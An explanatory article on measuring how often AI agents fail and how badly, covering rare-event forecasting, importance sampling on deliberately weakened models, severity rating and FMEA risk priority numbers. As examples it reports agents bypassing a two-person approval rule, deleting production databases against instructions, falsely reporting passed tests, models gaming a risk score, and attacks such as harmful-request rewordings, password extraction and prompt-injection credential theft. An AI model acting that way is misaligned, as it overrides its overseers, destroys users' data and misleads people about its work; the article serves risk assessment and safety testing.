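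Counting events separately when they occur together makes the estimate too high. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) addresses this problem in code, where reaching one new function can mean reaching several new pieces of code at once. For agents, recording only the first failure in each trace avoids some of the overcounting.

*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects the method's comparison with ecology, because it's often unclear whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability and because program outputs aren't independent. Deciding what counts as the same failure is at least as serious a problem for agents. If the person labelling the 12 single failures merged them into four broader categories of three each, no kind would appear exactly once and the estimate would drop from 1,200 a month to zero.

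### Forecasting from near-failures

Counting failures doesn't distinguish a task that nearly went wrong from one that was never close to going wrong. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this difference to forecast failures that haven't happened in testing.

One measure of how often a failure happens is a query's elicitation probability, the probability that the model's response to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. A model chooses its words partly at random, so it might refuse 9,999 identical requests for instructions to make chlorine gas and comply with the next one. That query's elicitation probability would be about one in 10,000.

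The forecast starts with a test set of, say, 1,000 queries. Each elicitation probability p becomes a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest scores and work out what share of queries scores at least that high, roughly 1/1,000 for the top score and 2/1,000 for the next. They then fit a straight line:

ln(share of queries) = a × score + b

To forecast the worst query among n, they set the share to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives −(ln n + b)/a. They justify this with extreme-value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, which predicts that many distributions have nearly straight upper tails on this kind of plot.

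Suppose, for example, that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. A tenfold increase in queries has cut the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line stays straight, every further tenfold increase cuts it by another third. The worst query in 10,000 would have a probability of about 0.2%, the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%, and the worst in a million about 6.5%. A test of 1,000 queries would probably have produced no failures.

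The worst query's probability isn't a frequency, though. For the expected number of failures, the team has to add up the probabilities of all the queries, using the line for those too rare to appear in the test. Jones and colleagues make a closely related forecast of the chance of at least one failure:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Researchers tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. From as few as 100 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while forecasts from a simpler method that assumed the scores followed a bell curve were too low 72% of the time.

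The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. For the chance of at least one failure, forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average. An error that large can change the ranking. If the true expected loss from credential theft were $500,000 a month, a forecast could put it at $25,000, below the expected loss from wrong file formats, or at $10 million.

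Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment on 10,000 queries, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses to each and checked them for a telltale keyword. Their forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, but the experiment required at least a million responses.

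The forecast did worse in a later test. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models they tried.

Schwarzer and Niekum found that the usual way of plotting the top scores tends to make forecasts too high. A bend in the tail can make them too high or too low. They are much too low when a dangerous kind of query is so rare that the test set has none. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were attacks optimised by computer against that model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. A line fitted to the scores of ordinary prompts could not predict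 what the attacks would do.

They solve this by training the model until the forecast fits it. In the password experiment, this cut the squared error about 60-fold and made the model much less likely to leak the password. They warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer. A company that rents its model from a developer may not be able to do this training.

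### Making the failure common, then correcting for it

Another way to measure a rare failure is to study a version of the model that fails often. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, build one by altering the model's internal activations as it writes, which weakens its tendency to refuse. They sample responses from this unsafe version and have another model judge which are harmful. Each harmful response then gets a weight according to how likely the original model was to write it:

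estimated failure rate = (1/k) × sum over the harmful responses of (original model's probability ÷ unsafe model's probability)

Here k is the total number of responses, including the harmless ones. Suppose the unsafe version gives 100 harmful responses out of 500, and the original model was 1,000 times less likely to write each of them. Each harmful response then counts as 0.001 of a failure. The total is 0.1, and dividing by k, which is 500, gives a rate of two in 10,000. Sampling 500 responses from the original model would most likely have found no failures.

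This technique, called importance sampling, is right on average as long as the unsafe version can produce every harmful response that the original can. Angell and colleagues tested it on five models with 313 harmful requests. Their estimates generally matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The comparison is less certain for the rarest failures because they had only 10,000 ordinary responses per request to check against.

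Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated much lower probabilities, down to one in a billion, in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They did this by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, to make a chosen event more likely. For events rarer than one in ten million, their method was on average over 800 times more efficient than ordinary sampling in the experiments that were easiest to check. But they used small models, and most of the events were the appearance of a particular word or word fragment in a short text. They chose these events because they could calculate the true probability another way, which nobody can yet do for a failure such as an agent deleting a database.

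The main danger is that the unsafe version fails in different ways from the original. A reader of Pernice and Aranguri's *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, which describes a related method, gave an example. Suppose the original model's usual insult is "buffoon", but altering the model makes only "numbskull" more likely. The estimate would then miss most of the original's insults.

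Reichherzer and colleagues ran into this problem with insecure code. For one task, the altered model produced none of the insecure programs that the original had written, and importance sampling gave estimates 60 to 80 times too low. They got better results there by measuring how quickly failures became rarer as they moved the altered model back towards the original, and extending that trend. In 37 of 41 tests, their estimate was within a factor of three of the rate from direct counting. The worst estimate was about eight times too low.

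Underestimating how often a failure happens does more damage than overestimating it if the low estimate leaves a disaster at the bottom of the ranking. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes scoring estimation methods in a way that can penalise underestimates more heavily.

The correction is harder for agents because they write long responses. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the weight of a response is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the two models' probabilities differ by 5% in the same direction at each of 1,000 tokens, the ratios multiply to a factor of about 10^21. A few responses can then dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies and left longer exchanges to future work. Their method also needs access to the model's parameters, which companies that rent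 a commercial model don't have.

### Attackers, updates and shared failures

All four methods assume that future tasks will resemble past ones, but attackers look for tasks that don't. The company's million clean tasks give an upper bound of three thefts per million only if the next million contain about as many attempted attacks. To measure how well the agent resists attacks, the team has to count attempts. If attackers tried ten times that month and always failed, their success rate could still be 26%, because attacks that work that often have a one-in-twenty chance of failing ten times in a row. If nobody tried, the clean month gives no evidence about whether an attack would work.

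An attacker can also try repeatedly. If a malicious bug report works one time in 100, filing 300 of them gives a 95% chance of at least one success. Changing the wording may be quicker. Angell and colleagues had a model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the most effective of 25 rewordings raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B from about one in eight million to 28%.

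Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who didn't adapt to the model's responses. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) similarly restricts the Good–Turing estimate to attackers with no more resources than the tester. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, calls for methods that can estimate the risk without finding the inputs that cause it, because there are too many possible inputs to search.

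Updating the model, its instructions or its permissions may change how often it fails. If the company changes its model every two months, it never collects more than two million tasks on any version. Even with no thefts in that time, the upper bound would be 1.5 thefts per million tasks, or $3,000,000 a month. The team can combine records from several versions only if it has reason to believe that the updates didn't affect the failure.

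A change in what users ask for can also make the forecast less accurate. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew their test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and their deployment prompts from the others, the forecast's squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

Finally, a company's million tasks are not independent if copies of one agent do them all. The copies share a model and instructions, so a change at a hosting provider could cause many of them to make the same mistake at once. Suppose the tasks come in 1,000 batches of 1,000, and whatever causes a theft affects a whole batch. The company then has 1,000 independent observations, not a million. By the rule of three, up to three batches a month could fail, causing 3,000 thefts instead of three.

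Shared failures also make a rare disaster harder to anticipate. The company loses one database every two months on average, and the average would be the same if it lost ten together once every 20 months. The expected loss would still be $500,000 a month, but each incident would cost $10 million. The chance of seeing any deletion in six million tasks would also fall from 95% to about 26%.

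## Rating how bad a failure is

The expected loss also depends on the average loss per occurrence. The imaginary company's table lists those losses, but a real team has to estimate them, and the same mistake can cause very different losses depending on where it happens.

### What makes one failure worse than another

A severity rating for an agent's failure has to reflect how large the loss is, how many people it affects, whether anyone can undo it, and how far the agent's permissions let the damage spread.

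Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 reported incidents into 12 kinds of failure. Every kind occurred both when a person took part in each step and when the system acted largely on its own, but people's ability to limit the damage differed between the two. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot kept telling a journalist that it loved him. He tried for two hours to get it to go back to searching the web, though he could have ended the conversation by closing the window. In 2025 Amazon's Kiro agent, which had inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes. It took an Amazon cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours, cutting off people who had never used the agent.

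Permissions matter because an agent can only do damage through its tools. One that can only read and analyse files may mislead its user, but it can't delete anything. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) found that tools for changing things, such as editing files or sending emails, rose from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein estimated use from downloads, which may not match how much agents used the tools.

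Deciding whether an action can be undone is harder than it sounds. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for fully restoring what an agent changed: there is a complete record of the earlier state, the person or company the agent works for can restore that state without outside help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The PocketOS deletion fails the second condition because Railway had to recover the data. A confidential email sent to the wrong person fails the third because deleting the message doesn't erase what the recipient has learned from it.

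Even a successful undo can destroy data. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent created a database table and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but also erased that row. If a company restores last night's backup to undo a failure, it should count today's lost orders as part of the damage.

Waghmare and Sufi point out that reversibility isn't a substitute for severity. Their definitions put a misdirected confidential email and an unrecoverable deletion in the same class, the most serious of five, although one costs an imaginary company $10,000 and the other $1,000,000.

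### Three ratings for one deleted database

People may rate a failure by the harm it did, the harm it typically does, or the worst harm it could credibly do, and these can differ widely. The failure at PocketOS reportedly caused a 30-hour outage. If Railway had kept no copy, PocketOS could have lost its customers' records for good and perhaps gone out of business.

Nobody knows the typical harm from such deletions, because news reports aren't a fair sample of them. DataTalks.Club also recovered its data, but Wang and colleagues list a case in which Google's Antigravity agent deleted an entire section of a user's drive while clearing one project's cache. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the data largely failed.

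To rate the imaginary company's unrecoverable deletions all three ways, suppose nine out of ten hit a database that staff can rebuild from other records for $200,000 each. The tenth destroys customer records and costs $8,200,000. The average cost is $1,000,000, as in the table.

| Harm the company rates | Loss per deletion | Frequency × loss, per month | Rank among the five known failures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
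| Typical harm | $200,000 | $100,000 | 3rd |
| Average harm | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | 1st |
| Worst credible harm | $8,200,000 | $4,100,000 | 1st |

Only the average harm gives the expected loss. Rating by the typical harm ignores the expensive tenth of deletions, which accounts for 82% of the money lost, while rating by the worst harm treats every deletion as that expensive. A team that used the cost of its latest deletion would have a 90% chance of recording $200,000 and ranking deletions too low.

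The worst credible harm is still worth recording, because one large loss could bankrupt the company even if the monthly average is low. A company with $5,000,000 in reserve, for example, might not survive a loss of $8,200,000. A harm should count as credible only if the agent could cause it, so losing the customer database isn't a credible outcome for an agent that has no access to it.

Keeping the ratings apart also helps with near misses. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) counts an impact as realised only if a real party suffered a real consequence. It treats a demonstration that an attack works on a live product as evidence of what an attacker could do. Cline's altered program would rate low for the harm that occurred and very high for the worst credible harm, since the intruder could have installed almost anything.

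### How autonomy changes the damage

An agent's mistake does no harm if someone catches it in time. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, give this its own term in the expected loss:

expected loss per decision = chance of failure × chance that a failure becomes harm at this level of automation × average size of the harm

One example gives invented figures for a lender that uses AI to assess 1,000 loan applications a month. The system fails on 3% of them, and each failure that gets through costs $50,000. With almost full automation, 85% of failures get through, and the lender loses $1,275,000 a month. If human reviewers catch 85% of failures instead, the loss falls to $225,000. Even if the reviewers cost $100,000 a month, the lender saves $950,000 a month without improving the model.

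The same split applies to deleted databases. Suppose the imaginary company's agent tries to delete a database that has no backup once a month on average, regardless of how closely people review its work. If a person stops half the attempts, one deletion happens every two months, which is the rate in the table. If the company lets the agent work without approval, every attempt succeeds and the expected loss doubles to $1,000,000 a month. If reviewers catch nine attempts in ten, the expected loss drops to $100,000 a month, and deletions fall from first place to third.

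Autonomy can also increase the harm. Srivastava and Sah note that an agent's failures may compound over several actions before anyone detects them. An agent that asks before sending each email might send a confidential document to one wrong person, while an agent that works through a mailing list without asking could send it to 500.

The formula assumes that automation doesn't affect how often the system fails. Srivastava and Sah admit that this may be wrong, since a company might test a highly automated system more thoroughly, or such a system might meet more unusual cases. They haven't tested the formula on data.

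In their one real example, Srivastava and Sah also confuse the harm that occurred with the expected harm. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes after a software error. They set that loss equal to the expected loss, put in 0.9 for automation and $500 million for the maximum exposure, and conclude that the failure had been about 98% likely. But a failure that causes a large loss may still have been unlikely.

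A company's level of automation may also rise without anyone deciding to raise it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Interrupting helps when a mistake unfolds slowly, but it probably wouldn't have prevented the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds.

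### How often agents do something irreversible

The same study estimated how risky agents' actions are. Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through its public API. Its model Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant there would be no consequences if the action went wrong, and 10 meant it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions, and a high score meant it seemed to be operating independently. The researchers then grouped similar actions and averaged their scores.

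Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy. Trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy. Anthropic gave Claude no fixed criteria for each score, so the scores are better for comparing actions than for judging any one of them. An average can also hide the most severe cases, because a group averaging 2.2 for risk might contain thousands of trivial trades and a few ruinous ones.

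About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, but this figure is probably too high because Claude sometimes mistakenly identified human involvement. Only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible.

If each of the imaginary company's million tasks takes 20 tool calls, 0.8% of those calls comes to 160,000 irreversible actions a month. Nearly all of them would be things the user wanted. The 20 misdirected emails and the occasional deleted database would make up about one in 8,000. So the 0.8% measures exposure, not how often an irreversible action is a mistake.

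The figure could be too high or too low. Claude judged each call separately, so it could miss harm that builds up over several steps. Some of the riskiest actions were probably security tests with no real consequences. Coding agents edit files repeatedly, which adds many reversible actions to the sample and lowers the share that are irreversible.

In November 2026 Waghmare and Sufi labelled 115 of 536 agent tools, or 21%, as irreversible. This newer figure is much higher but measures something different, because it counts each tool once, however often agents use it. An agent might read hundreds of files for every email it sends, so the irreversible fifth of its tools could easily account for under 1% of its actions.

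### Measuring severity separately from frequency

Suppose two agents manage files, and each completes 80% of its tasks. One agent's failures are misnamed folders, while the other sometimes permanently deletes shared documents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that tests of agents should report how bad failures are as well as how many there are.

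They gave a model the trace of each task and a list of rules, such as not changing a booking without the customer's consent. The model identified violations and rated errors from 0 to 10, taking account of the actual impact as opposed to the theoretical worst case. Rabanser and colleagues turned the ratings into weights of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. A task with several violations gets the weight of the worst one. The risk is then:

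risk = share of tasks with a violation × average weight of those tasks

An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 10% of tasks has the same risk, 0.025, as one that commits a high-severity violation in 2.5% of tasks. Reporting frequency and severity separately lets a team tell these agents apart.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on simulated customer service for an airline. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones. Most violations had low or moderate severity, and the most common was charging or refunding the wrong amount. High-severity violations were rare, but the test was too small to show how rare. Each model attempted 26 tasks five times, for a total of 130 attempts. By the rule of three, a model with no severe violations in 130 attempts could still commit one in up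 to 2.3% of attempts. The limit may be higher because repeated attempts at the same task are not independent.

The weights also understate severe failures in a ranking, because a high-severity violation counts only four times as much as a low one. Suppose the imaginary company rated false test reports as low and deleted databases as high. Its 1,000 false reports a month would score 250 and its deletions 0.5, so false reports would seem 500 times as important, even though the deletions cost over three times as much in dollars.

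Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent could behave well 99% of the time and cause catastrophic harm in the other 1%, and an average can hide that harm.

### How well raters agree

All these methods need a person or a model to judge severity, and two judges may disagree. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read reports of the same 10 incidents. They rated each incident on 10 kinds of harm, which gave 100 pairs of severity ratings. Their agreement, measured by a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.31.

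The statistic compares the raters' disagreement with what chance would produce:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between the raters ÷ average squared difference expected by chance)

Suppose two people rate four failures from 1 to 4. One gives 1, 1, 2 and 4, and the other gives 1, 2, 2 and 3. They differ by one point on two failures, so the average squared difference is 0.5. To find the average squared difference expected by chance, we compare each of the first person's ratings with all four of the second person's, which gives 2. Weighted kappa is 1 − 0.5/2, or 0.75. Because the differences are squared, a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference.

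Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. By convention, scores from 0.21 to 0.40 are called "fair". The score of 0.31 means that the reviewers' squared disagreement was 69% of what randomly shuffling one reviewer's ratings would produce.

MIT also tested eight models. Several matched or beat the reviewers' 0.31 on severity, but the comparison favours the models. MIT compared the reviewers' first ratings with each other, but it compared the models' ratings with those the reviewers settled on after discussion. Discussion probably removed some careless mistakes, which would make the settled ratings easier to agree with.

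Ten incidents and two reviewers are enough to show that informed people following the same instructions can disagree a lot about severity, but not how well experts agree in general or which model is the best rater. The 100 ratings provide less evidence than ratings of 100 separate incidents would, because each incident supplied ten of them and one confusing report could affect many ratings.

Clearer instructions did help with another part of the pilot, in which raters assigned incidents to risk levels under the EU's AI Act. Four of the eight models initially agreed with the reviewers less than chance would predict. After MIT clarified the instructions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the reviewers as much as they agreed with each other. But MIT developed and tested the clarifications on the same ten incidents, and it didn't try clarifying the instructions for rating severity.

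Raters also seem to agree more when the criteria describe things they can observe. Wang and colleagues defined their failure modes by evidence in the source reports and revised the definitions over more than sixteen rounds. Two of the researchers then independently coded 139 incidents and reached kappas of 0.74 to 0.93 for the failure modes and 0.95 for autonomy. They didn't rate severity, which may be harder.

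In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) tested a severity scale with observable criteria. Its seven levels depend on whether the agent's action was reversible, whether it reached another person or shared system, and whether it gave someone new access. Three models rated 188 traces, and their agreement was 0.91 on a similar statistic, Krippendorff's alpha. The task was easier than MIT's, since the models saw lists of the agent's actions instead of news reports, and half the traces contained no harm. The models also sometimes agreed on a wrong rating. The top level was for a chain of increasingly harmful actions, such as leaking a file and then deleting the evidence. There were three such chains, and all three models rated each one two levels too low.

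People can disagree even about reversibility. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tool labels with an AI's help, 75 of the new ratings matched the originals and 67 were more serious. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it.

A team can remove some of this guesswork by fixing its criteria in money, people and recovery time. The American military's four severity categories use thresholds for injuries and dollars in a similar way. The imaginary company might use a scale like this, taking the highest level that applies:

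| Level | Money lost | People affected | Time until work is back to normal |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | under $100 | only the user | under an hour |
| 2 | $100 to $9,999 | 2 to 10 | an hour to a day |
| 3 | $10,000 to $999,999 | 11 to 1,000 | a day to a week |
| 4 | $1,000,000 or more | over 1,000 | over a week |

The instructions also have to specify whether to rate the harm that occurred or the harm that could have occurred. Otherwise, one person might give the PocketOS deletion a 3 for its 30-hour outage, while another gives it a 4 because the data could have been lost permanently. That disagreement would lower the kappa even though both raters agree on the facts.

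A one-level disagreement between raters can change what the imaginary company fixes. If a rater put its unrecoverable deletions at level 3, with a loss of $100,000 each, the expected loss from them would be $50,000 a month. They would drop from first place to fourth, just above wrong file formats.

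## Failure mode and effects analysis and risk matrices

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) combines ratings of severity and frequency with a third rating of how likely a failure is to go unnoticed. It also covers failures that haven't happened yet, such as credential theft at the imaginary company.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) first appeared in an American military standard in 1949. Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s, and hospitals and makers of medical products now use it too (Barsalou, 2022, *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*). For years, parts suppliers had to follow separate handbooks for American and German carmakers. In 2019 the two countries' industry groups, AIAG and VDA, published a joint handbook.

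### The seven steps

VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) lists the joint handbook's steps as planning, structure analysis, function analysis, failure analysis, risk analysis, optimisation and documentation. In Quality Digest, William Levinson applies them to a drill press that makes four holes in a metal flange.

The team first decides what the analysis will cover. It then breaks the job into steps, such as placing a flange in the jig that holds it and drilling the holes, and writes down what each step is for. Next it asks how each step could fail. One failure mode is that the flange doesn't sit flat against the jig. The effect is holes in the wrong places, and the cause might be an inattentive worker or a loose jig.

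In the risk analysis, the team rates severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. A high detection rating means that the failure will probably get past every check. Levinson gives the flange a 7 for severity, because the part may be scrap, and 8 for both occurrence and detection, because the factory relies on workers being careful. The traditional way to combine the ratings is the risk priority number:

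RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

The flange scores 7 × 8 × 8, or 448 out of a possible 1,000. To improve on that, the factory wired the jig so that the drill wouldn't run unless the flange touched the jig in all three places. The wiring cost about $25 in the 1980s. Levinson lowers the detection rating to 2, which reduces the RPN to 112. Finally, the team documents the analysis and has to revisit the ratings whenever the process changes.

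### Scoring the six failures

Here are invented ratings for the imaginary company's agent, with the expected losses from the original table.

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN | Expected loss a month |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| False report that tests passed | 5 | 6 | 8 | 240 | $150,000 |
| Confidential email to the wrong person | 8 | 3 | 7 | 168 | $200,000 |
| Credential theft by prompt injection | 10 | 2 | 8 | 160 | unknown |
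| Unrecoverable deletion of a production database | 10 | 2 | 6 | 120 | $500,000 |
| Wrong file format | 2 | 9 | 3 | 54 | $40,000 |
| Unfinished task | 3 | 8 | 2 | 48 | $80,000 |

An unfinished task gets a 2 for detection because the user notices it immediately. A false test report gets an 8 because people tend to believe it until the code breaks, and a theft gets an 8 because thieves conceal what they do. The theft's occurrence rating is a guess, since one month without a theft is weak evidence of the true rate.

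This ranking is better than ranking by count, because it moves the two most common failures to the bottom. But the deleted database, which has the largest known expected loss, comes fourth. Its score is half that of false test reports, whose expected loss is less than a third as large.

Leaving out the detection rating, as some organisations do, makes this ranking worse. If we multiplied only severity and occurrence, false test reports would score 30, misdirected emails and unfinished tasks 24 each, deletions and thefts 20 each, and wrong file formats 18, so deletions would now rank below unfinished tasks.

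The main problem is that the ratings compress huge differences into ten steps. A deletion does 500,000 times as much harm as a wrong file format, but its severity rating is only five times as high. Wrong file formats are 40,000 times as frequent, but their occurrence rating is only 4.5 times as high. Deletions cost the company 12.5 times as much per month, yet multiplying the ratings gives 20 for deletions and 18 for wrong file formats.

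### Why the ratings shouldn't be multiplied

Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, explains why multiplying the ratings is a mathematical mistake. The ratings are ranks, so a severity of 10 is worse than a 5 but not necessarily twice as bad. Multiplication needs a scale with equal steps and a true zero, such as dollars. Fahrenheit has equal steps but no true zero, so 60° isn't three quarters as hot as 80°. Bowles (2005), in *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization*, concedes that the RPN is easy to apply but calls it "seriously flawed from a technical perspective".

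If a team defines its scales so that each step means a tenfold increase, it should add the ratings instead of multiplying them. A failure that costs $1,000 (10^3) and happens 100 times a month (10^2) would score 3 + 2 = 5. One that costs $100,000 (10^5) and happens once a month (10^0) would score 5 + 0 = 5. Both cost $100,000 a month, so the equal scores are correct.

Multiplying the ratings can give very different risks the same score. Levinson compares ratings of 10, 8, 3 and 3, 8, 10, which both give an RPN of 240. The first failure can kill a customer if inspection misses it, while the second can only annoy one. Franceschini and Galetto (2001) make the same point in *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes* with ratings of 8, 1, 1 and 2, 2, 2, which both give 8.

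Such ties are common because the 1,000 possible sets of ratings produce only 120 different RPNs. Wheeler looked at the 15 sets that give 360, a score higher than 86% of the others. By the car industry's definitions, one set describes a safety hazard that occurs without warning in about one car in three, and engineers have a moderately high chance of catching it before production. Another describes a fit-and-finish flaw that is just as common but that engineers can't catch at the design stage.

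Good detection can also offset a high severity rating. If the imaginary company installed a monitor that lowered the deletion's detection rating from 6 to 2, its RPN would drop from 120 to 40, the lowest of the six. This would be reasonable if the monitor stopped the command before it ran, but an alarm that goes off afterwards doesn't bring back the data. A factory has time to inspect a part before shipping it, but there was little time to catch the agent at PocketOS, which deleted a database in nine seconds.

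In the company's table, the detection rating also counts detection twice, because the rate of one deletion every two months already excludes attempts that somebody stopped.

Finally, a small change in one rating can reorder the ranking. Raising the deletion's occurrence rating from 2 to 3 would lift its RPN to 180 and move it from fourth place to second. People often disagree about ratings by a point or more, so the order of the middle three failures is unreliable.

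### Action Priority

The joint handbook replaces the RPN with a set of tables for "Action Priority" (AIAG, 2019). The team looks up the three ratings in the tables and reads off High, Medium or Low. If the result is High, the team must improve its controls or justify in writing why the existing ones are enough. If it's Medium, the team should do one or the other, and if it's Low, the team may do nothing.

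The tables give the most weight to severity, then to occurrence, then to detection. Levinson's potentially fatal failure comes out High and his annoying one Medium. This is the part of the table for the most severe failures, rated 9 or 10, as Barsalou reproduces it:

| Occurrence | Detection 1 | Detection 2–4 | Detection 5–6 | Detection 7–10 |
|---:|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | High | High | High | High |
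| 6–7 | High | High | High | High |
| 4–5 | Medium | High | High | High |
| 2–3 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Credential theft is High, with ratings of 10, 2 and 8. The deleted database is Medium, with ratings of 10, 2 and 6. Elsewhere in the table, misdirected emails and false test reports are also Medium, and wrong file formats and unfinished tasks are Low.

The deletion therefore ranks level with misdirected emails and false test reports, which both have higher RPNs, but still below credential theft. However, the handbook recommends that managers review any failure with a severity of 9 or 10 that is rated High or Medium. Of the three failures rated Medium, only the deletion would get this review.

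Putting severity first doesn't guarantee that a severe failure gets attention. The deletion would fall to Low, alongside wrong file formats, if its detection rating improved from 6 to 4. A failure with an occurrence rating of 1 is always Low, even if it is lethal and undetectable, which makes sense only if that rating is correct.

The handbook limits how good a rating can be based on the type of control. According to Quality Digest, a control that relies on people following rules can't get an occurrence rating better than 2, and human inspection can't get a detection rating better than 6. For an AI agent, a person who approves each command is a human inspector. An instruction such as "never delete a production database" is much like a rule for workers, and Summer Yue's agent ignored an instruction of this kind. Removing an agent's permission to delete databases comes closer to an occurrence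 rating of 1.

Barsalou generated 10,000 random sets of ratings to test whether the new system saves work. 5,141 sets needed action under an RPN threshold of 100, while the new system rated 3,199 as High, or 38% fewer. Acting on both High and Medium would take about as much work as using the RPN threshold. Real ratings aren't random, so a company's saving could be quite different.

If the imaginary company sought that saving by acting only on failures rated High, it would work on credential theft, which it has never seen, and ignore three failures that cost it $850,000 a month.

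### Other ways to combine the ratings

Wheeler suggests writing the ratings side by side as a code, with severity first, then occurrence, then detection, and sorting by the code. He prefers five levels per rating, but the company's ten-point ratings can be sorted in the same way. The resulting order is theft, deletion, misdirected email, false test report, unfinished task and wrong format. Apart from theft, whose expected loss is unknown, the failures fall in the same order when ranked by expected loss.

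The match is partly luck, because the costliest failures in the table also happen to be the most severe. One of Wheeler's readers asked whether a failure coded 811 should outrank one coded 799. Sorting by the code always puts the 811 failure first, even though it is only slightly more severe, it almost never happens, and people would almost certainly catch it.

Franceschini and Galetto also avoid multiplication, but they let a team give each scale an importance from 1 to 10. The team subtracts each importance from 11 to get that scale's minimum rating, then raises any lower rating to the minimum. A failure's score is the lowest of its three adjusted ratings. If severity has an importance of 10, occurrence 5 and detection 1, the minimum ratings are 1, 6 and 10. The deletion's ratings of 10, 2 and 6 then become 10, 6 and 10, so it scores 6. Theft and misdirected emails also score 6, ahead of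 false test reports at 5, unfinished tasks at 3 and wrong formats at 2.

If all three scales are equally important, however, the score is the lowest original rating. Deletions, thefts, unfinished tasks and wrong formats would all score 2. The method respects the order of the ratings, but the result still depends heavily on how important the team considers each scale.

### In defence of the RPN

Several engineers replied to Wheeler that they never follow the RPN blindly. One called it an aid to engineering judgment and pointed out that books on FMEA already require attention to any very severe failure, whatever its RPN. The older car industry handbook had such a rule for severities of 9 and 10. *FMEA*, a quick reference guide by Moore, Weber and colleagues (1997), also puts those failures first and treats better detection as the last option for reducing a risk.

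Another reader sorts failures into three classes by severity (9 to 10, 4 to 8, and 1 to 3) and uses the RPN only within each class. For the imaginary company, this puts theft first and the deleted database second, which fixes the worst ranking error. False test reports would still outrank misdirected emails, and wrong formats would still outrank unfinished tasks, but these errors would do less harm.

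A third defence is that severity can get too much attention. Christopher Vallee, another reader, described groups that put all their resources into work at 1,000 feet because a fall from there is worse, even when that work is under control and people have 60 incidents a month at 10 feet. This is a fair objection to Wheeler's code but a weaker defence of multiplying ranks, because the number and cost of incidents would show the problem more directly.

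One reader proposed replacing the ratings with real quantities: the dollar cost of the failure, its probability, and the probability that nobody detects it. These can validly be multiplied to give an expected loss. A team that has such figures doesn't need the ratings, which are mainly useful for a new agent with no history.

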